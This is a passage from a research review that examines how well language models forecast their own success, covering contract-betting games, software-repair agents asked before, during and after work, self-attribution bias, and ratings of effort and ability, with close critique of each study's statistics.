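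Among the other models, profit rose greatly for the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. Their AUROC rose only slightly, so the gain came mostly from declining more contracts. More capable models generally learned better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. AUROC improved somewhat for most models and got worse for several smaller ones.

Half the contracts are unsolvable, yet no model's average forecast fell to 50%, which Barkan and colleagues regard as a failure to learn from experience. This is a little unfair to a selective model, because it receives outcomes only for the contracts it accepts, and in the invented example 70% of those would succeed. A model that accepts every contract gets a representative record. By the ninth contract, it has typically failed four of the previous eight. If its chance of success were 85%, four or more failures would happen only about 2% of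 the time.

The instructions also encouraged models to decline. They described some contracts as very challenging and told the model that a failed contract was a sign of overconfidence and that it should be more judicious afterward. Another message before each new contract reminded it to reflect on its record. Sonnet 3.5's selectivity may therefore come as much from following instructions, or from general caution, as from working out how often it fails.

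### Whether decisions follow the stated forecasts

Barkan and colleagues tested whether each model's decisions followed the probabilities it stated. They grouped the decisions by the model's total profit at the time, from −$8 to $8, because a rational agent's willingness to take a risk may depend on how much money it has. Within each group, they looked for the probability threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. For every model, these thresholds correctly sorted nearly all of the decisions.

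Fitting a threshold guarantees some of that agreement. If a model accepts 95% of its contracts, a threshold set below all its forecasts will match at least 95% of its decisions. Some groups also contain very few decisions. A model that accepted everything would reach $8 in only two of the 512 sequences, and almost any two decisions fit some threshold.

The researchers then used the thresholds to infer how much each model valued money. Suppose the threshold at wealth w is p. When its forecast equals p, the model should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so the expected utility of accepting equals the utility of its current wealth:

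p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here u(w) is the utility of having w dollars. The scale is arbitrary, so u(0) is set to 0 and u(1) to 1, and the other utilities are calculated from these. If the threshold at zero wealth is 80%, for example, then u(−1) must be −4, which means losing a dollar matters four times as much as gaining one.

Barkan and colleagues report that utility rose with wealth for every model, as it should for a rational agent. But the calculation could hardly have given any other result. The equation can be rearranged as:

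u(w + 1) − u(w) = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

For any threshold strictly between 0 and 100%, the factor in the first bracket is positive, so if one extra dollar adds utility, every extra dollar does. Setting u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1 ensures that the first dollar adds utility. The evidence for rationality therefore depends only on how well the thresholds fit.

Every model was also risk averse at every level of wealth: it accepted a bet with equal stakes only at better than even odds. Most were about equally risk averse at any wealth above about −$2, and less risk averse below that. Barkan and colleagues see a weak resemblance to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people treat gains and losses.

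The inferred preferences can be strange if taken literally. A constant threshold of 80%, for example, implies that each extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much as the one before. A simpler explanation is that the model discounts its own forecasts. In the invented example, contracts with an 80% forecast succeed only 30% of the time. A model that had learned this would decline them and accept only those with a 90% forecast, even if it were not risk averse. The fitted threshold would still make it look strongly risk averse, because the calculation assumes that the model believes its stated forecasts.

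The published explanation for the improvement has changed. The abstract of an earlier version, *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, credits the Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 with "increasing their risk aversion". The later paper attributes the improvement to reduced overconfidence, and explains that a small drop in a risk-averse model's forecasts can make it decline many more contracts. This would happen if most forecasts had been just above a fixed threshold. The analysis cannot separate the two explanations because it pools early and late contracts at the same level of wealth. Fitting separate thresholds to early and late contracts would show whether the threshold moved.

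### What the link between forecast and decision means

In the contract game, the model writes a numerical forecast and then its decision in the same reply. The decision could follow from the forecast simply because the forecast is already in the context. The model may also already lean toward accepting or declining and give a forecast to match.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured confidence separately from the decision to abstain. Models answered 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions, then got the same questions again with an option to abstain. The probability GPT-4o assigned to its first answer, corrected for overconfidence, predicted whether it later abstained. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when this probability was about 77%, so it also seemed to require much better than even odds,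 though its prompt included the phrase "better to be safe than sorry".

To test for a causal effect, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B while it was deciding whether to answer or abstain. They first found a pattern that distinguished high-confidence trials from low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted it. The model abstained in 66.5% of trials at the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest push toward high confidence. The pattern therefore affects the decision, but it isn't clear that it represents confidence. The researchers had sorted the trials by how much more probability the model gave to its best answer than to abstaining, so the pattern may partly represent an inclination to abstain.

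A later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), gives more reason to doubt stated numbers. Kumaran had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to show the answer to a user or withdraw it. The models did not know about the later decision when they gave the rating. For four models without reasoning, on two sets of questions, confidence ratings chosen from ten verbal labels predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher.

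Such a gap could arise even if the ratings held only information about correctness, because a decision made by comparing a rating with a threshold will match the rating better than correctness does. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that overlapped with the probabilities the model had given its answers. The remainder still predicted the decision, but it predicted correctness little better than chance. The model gave these ratings after answering, and forecasts may behave differently. Still, if a stated probability partly expresses willingness to go ahead, it will agree closely with decisions in the contract game whether or not it predicts success well.

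The contract game also had only one set of stakes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied them. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one cost a penalty λ, and abstaining scored zero. An agent that wants the highest expected score should answer only if its confidence is at least:

Threshold = λ ÷ (1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% with equal stakes, as in the contract game, and 91% with a penalty of 10 points. Wang and colleagues tested ten models on questions ranging from grade-school math to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and found that the models almost never abstained, even with a penalty of 100 points. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%, but only 26% of its decisions to answer or abstain followed the threshold rule.

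Applying the rule externally to GPT-5-mini's stated confidence raised its score from −0.54 to −0.09 (after division by 1 + λ), still below the zero it would have scored by abstaining from every question. The model was so overconfident that it had a net loss even when the rule was applied correctly.

The two sets of results are compatible. Barkan and colleagues never changed the stakes, so a model with one fixed, fairly high threshold would look rational in their game but fail badly in Wang and colleagues' test. The contract prompt also encouraged models to decline when unsure, whereas Wang and colleagues encouraged answering by asking for the model's "best answer", even in a version that told it to abstain when it lacked confidence.

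The wording of a prompt can strongly affect whether a model abstains. When Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain below a stated level of confidence, the prompt they used for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 until that level reached 80%. A paraphrase worked. The good fit between forecasts and decisions in the contract game therefore applies to that prompt and those stakes, and a user with different stakes would have to test it again.

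### Tasks that every model solved or every model failed

Barkan and colleagues wanted every model to be able to solve the same half of the contracts, so they used only the 271 BigCodeBench tasks that all the original models had solved and the 193 that all of them had failed. They left out the other 676, on which the models' results differed. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the set was built, so for each of these models the researchers replaced any task on which its result differed from that of the original models.

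This makes the models' profits comparable, but it also means that the game cannot reward self-knowledge as such. The right decision on each original contract is the same for every model, so a model could earn the full $0.50 just by knowing which Python problems language models in general can solve. Knowing its own particular weaknesses as well would earn it nothing more, because the game contains no task that it fails and the others solve.

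Models often fail the same tasks in this benchmark. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) tested six models on the benchmark's 148 hardest tasks. All six failed 76 and all six solved 14, so their results differed on only 58. Knowing how hard tasks are in general could therefore account for a good part of the AUROC in the first experiment too, although that experiment did include the tasks on which the models differed.

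Removing the tasks in the middle should also make solvable and unsolvable contracts easier to tell apart than tasks in an ordinary queue. Faulty tests make them harder to tell apart. Some of the 193 tasks that every model failed may have been impossible to pass because of their tests rather than hard, and a careful reader of the task description would have accepted them.

The results are less precise than one would expect from the number of sequences. The 512 contracts at each position came from a pool of 464 tasks, and 512 random draws would cover about 300 different tasks. The first contract has no history before it, so repeated tasks come with an identical prompt and add very little information. The published confidence intervals for AUROC treat all 512 forecasts as independent observations, so they are probably too narrow.

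In both experiments, Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning in the models that have it, so that every forecast came before any attempt at the task. But the models also had to attempt the tasks without reasoning, which is not how people normally use them for difficult code. The researchers consider this a significant limitation, and in a third experiment they allowed reasoning on software repairs too long for a model to complete within its hidden reasoning.

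## Software agents asked before, during and after the work

A repair to a large codebase can take dozens of commands, so experimenters can let the model reason freely and still get a forecast before most of the work. They can also ask again during and after the work to see whether the estimates improve as the model learns more about the task. Two studies that did this with software repairs reached partly opposite results.

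### Three copies of one model

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of repairs that change 107 lines of code across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex completed 35% of them, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%, in runs of up to about 15 minutes. Separate copies of each model estimated the chance that its repair would succeed. Because the copies were equally capable, differences between their estimates should come mainly from what each one received.

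| Copy asked | What it received |
|---|---|
| Before the work | The task description and the original code |
| During the work | The record of the run so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps |
| After the work | The task description, the finished patch and the code with the patch applied |

All the copies could search the code and its version history, but none could run the tests. An engineer would normally run a patch before approving it. The copy that judged the finished work was therefore an inadequate reviewer, for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge.

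| Model | Success rate | Average forecast before | Average estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were very overconfident at both points. Their forecasts before the work had Brier scores of 0.33 for GPT, 0.34 for Claude and 0.77 for Gemini, all worse than the 0.25 that comes from always forecasting 50%. Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%, so they could hardly vary from task to task.

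For every model, AUROC was higher before the work than after it, although the copy asked afterward had more information. But the 95% intervals are wide: GPT's is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Claude's is 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. None of the three differences is statistically significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that all three are in the same direction. If seeing the patch made no difference, all three would still be in the same direction one time in four, and more often if the models' results on the same 100 tasks are correlated.

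It is safer to conclude that seeing the finished patch gave the copies no large advantage. The forecasts made before the work may also have had little predictive value, since the intervals for GPT and Claude both extend down to about 0.50.

The two estimates may contain different information. Taking the higher of them for each task gave GPT an AUROC of 0.68, better than either estimate alone. Claude's rose only to 0.65, and Gemini's stayed at 0.51. Kaddour and colleagues tried three combinations, including this one, so the gain for GPT could be luck. Taking the higher estimate also made overconfidence worse.

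### A patch that looks right

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what makes the task hard. In one example, the task was to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. The copy asked beforehand gave a 45% chance of success. It wrote that the agent would need the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software underneath the browser, and would have no outside reference to check it against. The copy that saw the finished patch gave 82% and wrote that the "logic seems sound", but the patch failed.

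This could happen because the missing name is still an unsolved problem before the work starts, while a finished patch has to contain some name. A reviewer who cannot look up the name or run the code sees a change that looks tidy and complete, whether the name is right or wrong.

The changes in average confidence give this explanation little support, however. If patches generally reassured reviewers, confidence should have risen when they saw the patch. It rose by about three points for GPT, fell by three for Claude and fell by 22 for Gemini. Reassurance could still have lowered AUROC if it came mainly from faulty patches. Telling the reviewers to look for bugs raised Claude's AUROC back to 0.64, which fits this explanation, but it didn't help GPT.

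### Doubt during the run

In the login repair described earlier, confidence rose from 72% before the work to 78% during it and 92% after it. Such a rise was unusual. Average confidence fell between the first checkpoint and the last, from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's.

Average confidence on successful and failed runs stayed within five points throughout, so falling confidence gave users little basis for stopping failing runs early. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on successful runs (by 46 points) than on failed ones (by 38). Its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, while GPT's stayed at about 0.53. Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but with only 22 successes the margin of error is about 0.14 either way.

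After the models watched the work, GPT's overconfidence shrank from 32 points to 12, and Claude's estimates went from 31 points too high to 10 points too low. Nearly all of this change came from lowering the estimates for successful and failed runs alike, so calibration alone overstates how much the models learned from watching.

The doubt may have come more from the work being unfinished than from its quality. At the 75% checkpoint, the copy saw only a partial repair and was told to consider whether the agent had found the root cause and whether there were signs of confusion. Claude's average estimate was back up to 61% when a copy judged the finished patch.

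### The acting model asked after every tool call

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues questioned the model doing the work. They used 499 of the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out one because of a technical problem, and tested five OpenAI and five Claude configurations, two of each with reasoning. The model could make up to 70 tool calls, each running a command on the machine. After every call, they told it how many it had used and asked it to estimate its chance of completing the repair. It gave one more estimate after submitting its work.

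The instructions emphasized good calibration. Agents were told that the evaluation measured the accuracy of their estimates, not their success at the repair, and that a task might be impossible. They gave their first estimate after one tool call, so it was not strictly prospective, but one command out of a possible 70 rarely reveals much about whether the repair will succeed.

All ten configurations were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. AUROC was significantly higher after submission than at the first estimate for only four of the ten configurations: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off. Barkan and colleagues had expected estimates to improve as the models got to know the task.

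The reasoning models did no better than the others, and some did worse. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) likewise found that agents on long, specialized tasks overestimated their own scores on average, and that the amount of reasoning had almost no effect on this overestimation.

For the Sonnet models, AUROC rose in the early steps and later fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on repairs they later completed and slowly on those they later failed. Suppose confidence starts at 60% on every task. By the tenth call, it has reached 90% on the successes and 70% on the failures, which separates them perfectly. By the fortieth call, it has reached 90% on the failures too, and the separation is gone. Several Sonnet models regained some of the lost separation when they reflected on their submitted work.

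Some of the early rise may come from how finished runs were scored. When a model submitted its repair early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward to all later steps. An AUROC at the thirtieth call therefore compares finished runs with runs still in progress, and quick runs are probably easier. The length of a run can be a good predictor of success. In three simulated environments, Hathidara predicted success from only the step number and the length of the model's output, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.86. The first estimate avoids this problem because every run is at the same point when it is made.

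### The acting model or a separate copy

Confidence fell during the work in one study but rose in the other for the Sonnet models. One difference between the studies is that Kaddour and colleagues asked a fresh copy of the model, while Barkan and colleagues asked the model that had done the work, with all of it still in its context.

There is good evidence that a model can judge its work less accurately when the work appears in its own part of the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had GPT-5 write patches for SWE-bench tasks and rate their correctness from 0 to 10. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 when the patch appeared in a new conversation as material from the user, 0.92 when GPT-5 rated it in the turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it rated it in the same response. Ratings rose in the last two cases, most of all for wrong patches. Simply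 telling a model that it had written something did not produce the bias unless the work also appeared in the model's own part of the conversation.

During a long repair, the conversation fills up with the model's own work, so this bias could grow with every step. That would explain why the Sonnet models became more confident even on repairs they were failing, and why fresh copies of them did not.

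It does not explain the rest of the results. GPT-4o worked under the same conditions as the Sonnet models and lost confidence. The fresh copies that judged finished patches were still overconfident by 34 to 55 points. Their AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58 are far below the 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues found in a new conversation, so the faults in the patches Khullar and colleagues used must have been much easier to spot.

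*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison, testing agents on engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. After each run, the same model read the log in a new conversation and estimated the run's score. These estimates were 21 points too high on average. The agents' own estimates during the work (a stated expectation if there was one, otherwise their latest measurement) were 25 points too high. If agents were overconfident mainly because they were doing the work themselves, the gap between the two figures should be much larger.

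Kaddour and colleagues also tested whether a model favors its own work, by having GPT and Gemini rate each other's patches in a sample of 25. Both models rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher than Gemini's. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's 91% and its own 72%. The researchers interpret this as self-preference in GPT and the opposite in Gemini, but GPT completes more of the tasks, so both models may have rated its patches higher because they were better.

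The two studies differed in other ways that could matter as much. They had no models in common and used different sets of repairs. The acting model's context included its earlier estimates, which may have pulled later ones toward them, and the results of every command it had run. The copy that judged a finished patch had only the patch and the code.

The kind of task probably matters most. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, also asked acting models for their confidence at every step, but on web research and expert-level questions. Five open-weight models had an average AUROC of at most 0.60 halfway through their runs and 0.85 at the end. Final confidence was 15 points higher than the average over the first 70% of the run when the answer was right, and 6 points lower when it was wrong. So an acting model's confidence does not always rise as it works.

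Li, Yu and colleagues attribute the poor early estimates to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent web searching, 87% of runs abandoned a line of search at least once, and the average run did so 8.5 times. An agent's confidence in a search it later drops is a poor guide to whether its final answer is right. By the end, the model can check its answer against every clue in the question, and an answer that fits them all is usually right.

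Failed software repairs often show no obvious sign of failure, because a patch can look complete and still fail tests that the model has never seen. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) found that records of failed runs also look clean on AppWorld, a set of tasks where confidence stated after the work had an average AUROC of 0.72. The study left two other environments out of its comparison because their records showed the failure, which made the judgment too easy.

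Agents' estimates of their own success seem to improve as they work when they can observe the effects of their actions. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as embodied agents, which control a body in a real or simulated space. The models generally forecast nearly complete success before starting, then lowered their forecasts toward the actual result as they worked. Their judgments afterward were more accurate than their initial forecasts.

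Asking the acting model instead of a copy may therefore explain some of the Sonnet models' growing confidence, but probably not the whole disagreement. A direct test would stop a run partway through, put the same question to the acting model and to a fresh copy given the full record of the run, and repeat this over several hundred tasks.

### The newest agents and tasks lasting hours

Kaddour and colleagues' runs lasted minutes, and none of the models in either study is newer than GPT-5.2-Codex. A search of research preprints in early December 2026 found no experiment in which GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 predicted, before starting a task, whether it would succeed. It also found no experiment in which any model made such a prediction for a task lasting hours. The search did not cover the documents companies publish with their models, which may contain such results.

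Such forecasts would be especially valuable on long tasks. In *OWE-Bench*, one attempt cost an average of $105 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $235 with GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than GPT-6.2 Astra. But Cole and colleagues collected their estimates from the logs of finished runs, so they are retrospective.

The tasks include designing an aircraft and speeding up a database. Agents could test their solutions on some cases, while others stayed hidden until grading. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of the best result attainable. All 14 models overestimated their scores on the hidden cases, by 13 to 40 points, and Gemini 4 Argon overestimated the most. The models also gave ranges that should have contained the true score 80% of the time, but the ranges contained it 55% of the time. In nearly all the misses, the true score was below the range.

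The models underestimated how much worse their solutions would do on unfamiliar cases. Scores were 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the provided ones, but the models expected a drop of only 5.5 points. In half of the runs, the models mentioned that the solution might not carry over to new cases, but their estimates in those runs were just as inflated as in the rest. In the dark-mode example, however, the copy that named the main risk beforehand also gave a fairly low forecast.

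The way Cole and colleagues chose their tasks probably exaggerates the overconfidence. They rejected any task on which a leading agent got two-thirds of the way to the best attainable score. A model that was well calibrated on ordinary engineering work would therefore look overconfident on the remaining tasks.

Each model made eight attempts at each task, and its estimates did contain some information about which attempts had gone well. Picking the attempt with the highest estimate gave 41% of the improvement over a random pick that always picking the best attempt would have given. Picking by the score on the provided test cases, which was often available to the model, gave 50%.

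*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) collected forecasts from recent models before the work, but of running time rather than success. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 each read 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks and estimated how many minutes they would need for each. They then did the tasks in separate runs with no time limit. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three models, while the median running time was 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol.

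Between 63% and 83% of the running-time forecasts were too long, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take. Models that are too optimistic about success can therefore still be too pessimistic about time. The forecasts also rose roughly in proportion to the actual running times, so the models could tell long tasks from short ones. Much of Sol's error was a consistent overestimate by a factor of about three, which a user could correct by dividing its forecasts by three.

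The models may have started from how long a person would need and not reduced it enough. In a preliminary study, an earlier version of Fable forecast that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as it would, and Sol forecast about three times as long, so both at least distinguished their own speed from a person's. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked only about time, though the same design could also have produced forecasts of success on the 11 of 18 benchmarks that define success and failure.

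## Asking about effort, ability and whole types of task

The experiments so far asked models about their confidence or their chance of success. People also judge how well they will do from how much effort a task seems to need and how good they are at that kind of task. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's ratings of effort and ability predict its failures better than its confidence does.

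The researchers gave 12 models 38 tasks in eight domains, including coding, math, science and understanding people. The standard tasks came from BIG-Bench, an older collection of varied tests, and the hard ones from newer sets such as Humanity's Last Exam. After answering each question, the model gave seven ratings from 1 to 10. Three concerned competence: the effort it had spent, how well it had understood the problem, and its ability to solve it. Three concerned feelings: how pleasant the work was, whether it had helped the model's goals, and how it had affected the model's self-esteem. The last rating was confidence. The researchers don't claim that models have feelings or self-esteem, and test only whether the ratings predict errors.

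### Effort as a sign of failure

Bhattacharyya and colleagues reversed the effort scale before calculating AUROC, so an effort rating of 2 counts as a stronger sign of success than a rating of 8. This assumes that harder questions take models more work and that models get them wrong more often, though extra work on a given question might also make success more likely. The results supported the assumption, since higher effort went with more errors on average, even among questions and answers of similar length.

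It is unclear what effort means for a language model. The ratings correlated only weakly with response length (0.14 on standard tasks), so they reflect more than how much the model wrote. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that one small model stated lower confidence the longer it had reasoned, with a correlation of −0.41. The correlation was still −0.36 after a correction for question difficulty, which could both lengthen the reasoning and lower confidence.

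Ratings of effort and ability were usually the best predictors, and ratings of feelings predicted little. Using each model's best rating instead of its confidence raised AUROC on standard tasks by an average of 10.1 points (0.101) for proprietary models and 8.4 for open ones. On hard tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points, respectively.

Confidence ratings may predict failure poorly partly because models use so little of the scale. They rated their confidence 10 out of 10 in 37% of cases, but gave the lowest effort rating in only 6%. Ties pull AUROC toward 0.5, so a rating that varies more has an advantage. People seem to differ from models. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite a study of short logic problems in which people's confidence predicted their errors better than their effort ratings did.

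Averaged across models, effort also had the lowest calibration error and the highest resolution in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score. On hard tasks, its resolution averaged 0.046, compared with 0.020 for confidence. Confidence exceeded the success rate by an average of 42 points, and reversed effort by 13.

The calibration result means less than the resolution result, because an effort rating of 4 is not a probability. The researchers rescaled every rating to run from 0 to 1 and treated it as a chance of success, so any rating that stays near the middle of the scale will look fairly well calibrated when success rates are middling. They discount the good calibration of the pleasantness ratings for this reason, which may apply to effort as well.

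### Reasoning and recall

Three other language models sorted the tasks by the kind of thinking they require. Effort was the best predictor for most kinds of reasoning, while ability and confidence did better on recall. On procedural tasks, such as programming or counting, AUROC was 0.77 for effort and 0.68 for confidence. On factual tasks, it was 0.86 for ability, 0.83 for confidence and 0.68 for effort. The lower figure for effort on factual tasks is plausible, since failing to recall a fact need not take more work than recalling it.

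The factual group contained only four tasks, which varied widely in difficulty. Models averaged 93% on a task about the periodic table, while most of the main models got 14% to 22% on AA-Omniscience, a set of obscure factual questions. Much of the high AUROC could therefore come from telling easy tasks from hard ones. But when AUROC was calculated within each task, it was still about 0.085 higher for factual tasks than for conceptual ones. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) found a similar pattern in 33 models on MMLU. Their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones best on applied professional knowledge, and worst on formal reasoning and natural science.

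### How much the choice of rating inflates the gain

The gains of 7 to 10 points compare confidence with the best of seven ratings, chosen after the results were in. Confidence was one of the seven, so the gain could not be negative. But with roughly 3,200 questions in each set, luck alone would make the best of seven equally good ratings beat any particular one by only about 1.4 points on average, and by less if the ratings are correlated.

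The best rating differs by model and by task, which is a bigger problem for a user who has no results yet. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues pooled all the models and compared ratings within each category of task, confidence had an average AUROC of 0.664. Always using effort instead raised the average to 0.682, and choosing the best rating for each category raised it to 0.710. For GPT-5.2 mini, effort did worse than confidence under all five ways of categorizing the tasks.

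The AUROCs within single tasks were also low. Even with the best rating chosen separately for each model and task, they averaged about 0.68 on tasks requiring quick judgments and 0.64 on tasks requiring deliberate reasoning. Chance inflates the best rating's AUROC much more within single tasks because they have fewer questions. The best of seven unrelated ratings with no predictive value would average about 0.56 on a task with 150 questions and about 0.60 on one with 60.

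Pooling tasks of very different difficulty can produce much higher scores. In one comparison, plain ratings of effort or ability reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.89, roughly matching or beating several elaborate methods of asking for confidence. Its tasks included pronouncing Japanese characters, on which models averaged 4%, and causal reasoning, on which they averaged 89%. With equal numbers of questions from those two tasks, a model that gave every causal question the same rating and every Japanese question the same lower one would have an AUROC of 0.93.

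The same thing happens on a finer scale. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) measured how much higher models scored each word they wrote than the next-best option. This margin had an AUROC of 0.80 when comparing right and wrong answers to different questions, but 0.58 when comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question. The pooled figure was 0.80 because 99% of the pairs contained answers to different questions.

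Effort ratings seem to depend heavily on how difficult a task is. The 12 models agreed much more closely in their effort ratings than in their confidence ratings. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the 12, rate how hard each question is for a language model. They then measured how much each self-rating improved a statistical prediction of success, on a scale where 0.2 is excellent. On standard tasks, when the prediction already accounted for length, effort added 0.088 and confidence 0.058. When it accounted for Opus's difficulty rating instead, effort added 0.008 and confidence 0.010, so effort no longer improved the prediction more than confidence did.

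Larger models gave lower effort ratings on the same standard tasks, so the ratings reflect something about the model too. But a lower average rating doesn't help anyone choose between questions.

### Ratings made before the task

In a separate experiment, Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked six models to give ratings before answering. They changed the effort question to how much effort the model would need to solve the task correctly. Depending on the prompt, the model rated its confidence, effort, ability or all three, then either answered or abstained in the same reply. The questions came from nine of the hard sets. To find out which ones each model could answer correctly, the researchers also ran it without the option to abstain.

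To score the ratings, the researchers sorted the questions from most to least promising. They calculated the success rate among the questions above each possible cut-off, then averaged these rates. Uninformative ratings would score close to the overall success rate.

| Model | Overall success rate | Confidence | Effort | Ability | Average of all three | Question set only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
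| GPT-5.2 mini | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Effort ratings lost their advantage over confidence ratings when models gave them before attempting the tasks. Effort did better than confidence in only two of the six models, and the two ratings had the same mean, 0.55. The average of the three ratings did better than confidence in five models, with a mean of 0.59. This may be because three questions cover more than a single question does, but averaging also breaks ties and reduces noise. A fairer comparison would use the average of three differently worded questions about confidence.

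The last column, calculated from the published sample sizes and success rates, gives the score for a ranking that orders the nine question sets by the model's success rate and treats all questions within a set alike. This score averages 0.56, slightly more than confidence or effort alone. A model isn't told its success rate on each set, so it needs some knowledge to match this ranking. But for most of the models, the scores are no evidence that a single rating can identify which questions within a set the model will fail. Claude and Qwen are exceptions, since all their ratings score higher than the ranking by set.

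Asking about effort led to better abstention than asking about confidence in five of the six models, although the difference was large only for Claude and DeepSeek. Much of Claude's improvement came from declining more of the math questions from Humanity's Last Exam. It declined 67% of them after rating effort, compared with 36% after rating confidence. Since it got only 4% of these questions right when it had to answer, declining more of them raised its overall accuracy. It got 3% right among those it still chose to answer after rating effort, so it had not identified the few it could do (there were only about 20).

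Claude was far more selective on AA-Omniscience. After rating effort, it declined 61% of the questions and got 50% of the rest right, compared with 22% when it had to answer everything. GPT-5.2 mini was almost as selective without rating anything first. Models may therefore be able to predict which individual facts they will fail to recall, while recognizing difficult math only as a category.

A model that reasons before it replies may already have worked out an answer by the time it gives these ratings, so they are prospective only in the looser sense.

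### Forecasts for a whole type of task

Someone deciding whether to use a model for a new kind of work may have only a description of the work, not individual questions. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested whether models can forecast their performance from such a description. The models had to predict one column of a table from the others, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether a taxi ride will be long, without seeing any solved examples ("zero-shot").

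Ren and colleagues described 31 data sets to four models, the newest of them GPT-4o, and asked each model to rate its skill or predict its score. The answers had essentially no correlation with performance for the three smaller models and some correlation for GPT-4o, though with only 31 data sets these correlations are imprecise. The spread of a model's predictions across the rows of a data set was a much better signal. When a model gave similar predictions for every row, it usually performed badly. The spread accounted for 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's performance and 27% of the variation in that of a small Llama model. Measuring the spread requires running the model on some rows, but it doesn't require knowing the right answers.

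Ren and colleagues created 285 further tasks by having the models predict other columns of the same tables. For GPT-4o-mini, 81% of the variation in performance was between tasks from the same data set, so knowing the subject of the data would not have helped much in predicting performance. Some columns are hard for any method to predict from the rest. When the researchers divided the model's score by that of a conventional program trained on the data, the share of variation within data sets fell to 47%. A poor forecast from a description may therefore be due as much to ignorance of the data as to ignorance of the model's own skill.

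The models often did better on single rows. The closer a prediction was to 0% or 100%, the more likely it was to be right, and on some tasks this signal had an AUROC of nearly 0.9. This comparison favors the single rows, because the signal comes from the model's answer, while the skill ratings came before the model had seen any rows.

### Good at one and poor at the other

Forecasting success on a whole type of task takes different information from forecasting it on single questions. For a type of task, a model needs an estimate of how often it succeeds at such tasks, and its training text may describe only older models. To rank single questions by how likely it is to get them right, it needs a cue that varies from one question to the next, such as how easily it produces an answer. A description of a task type doesn't provide such a cue because it contains no question to try.

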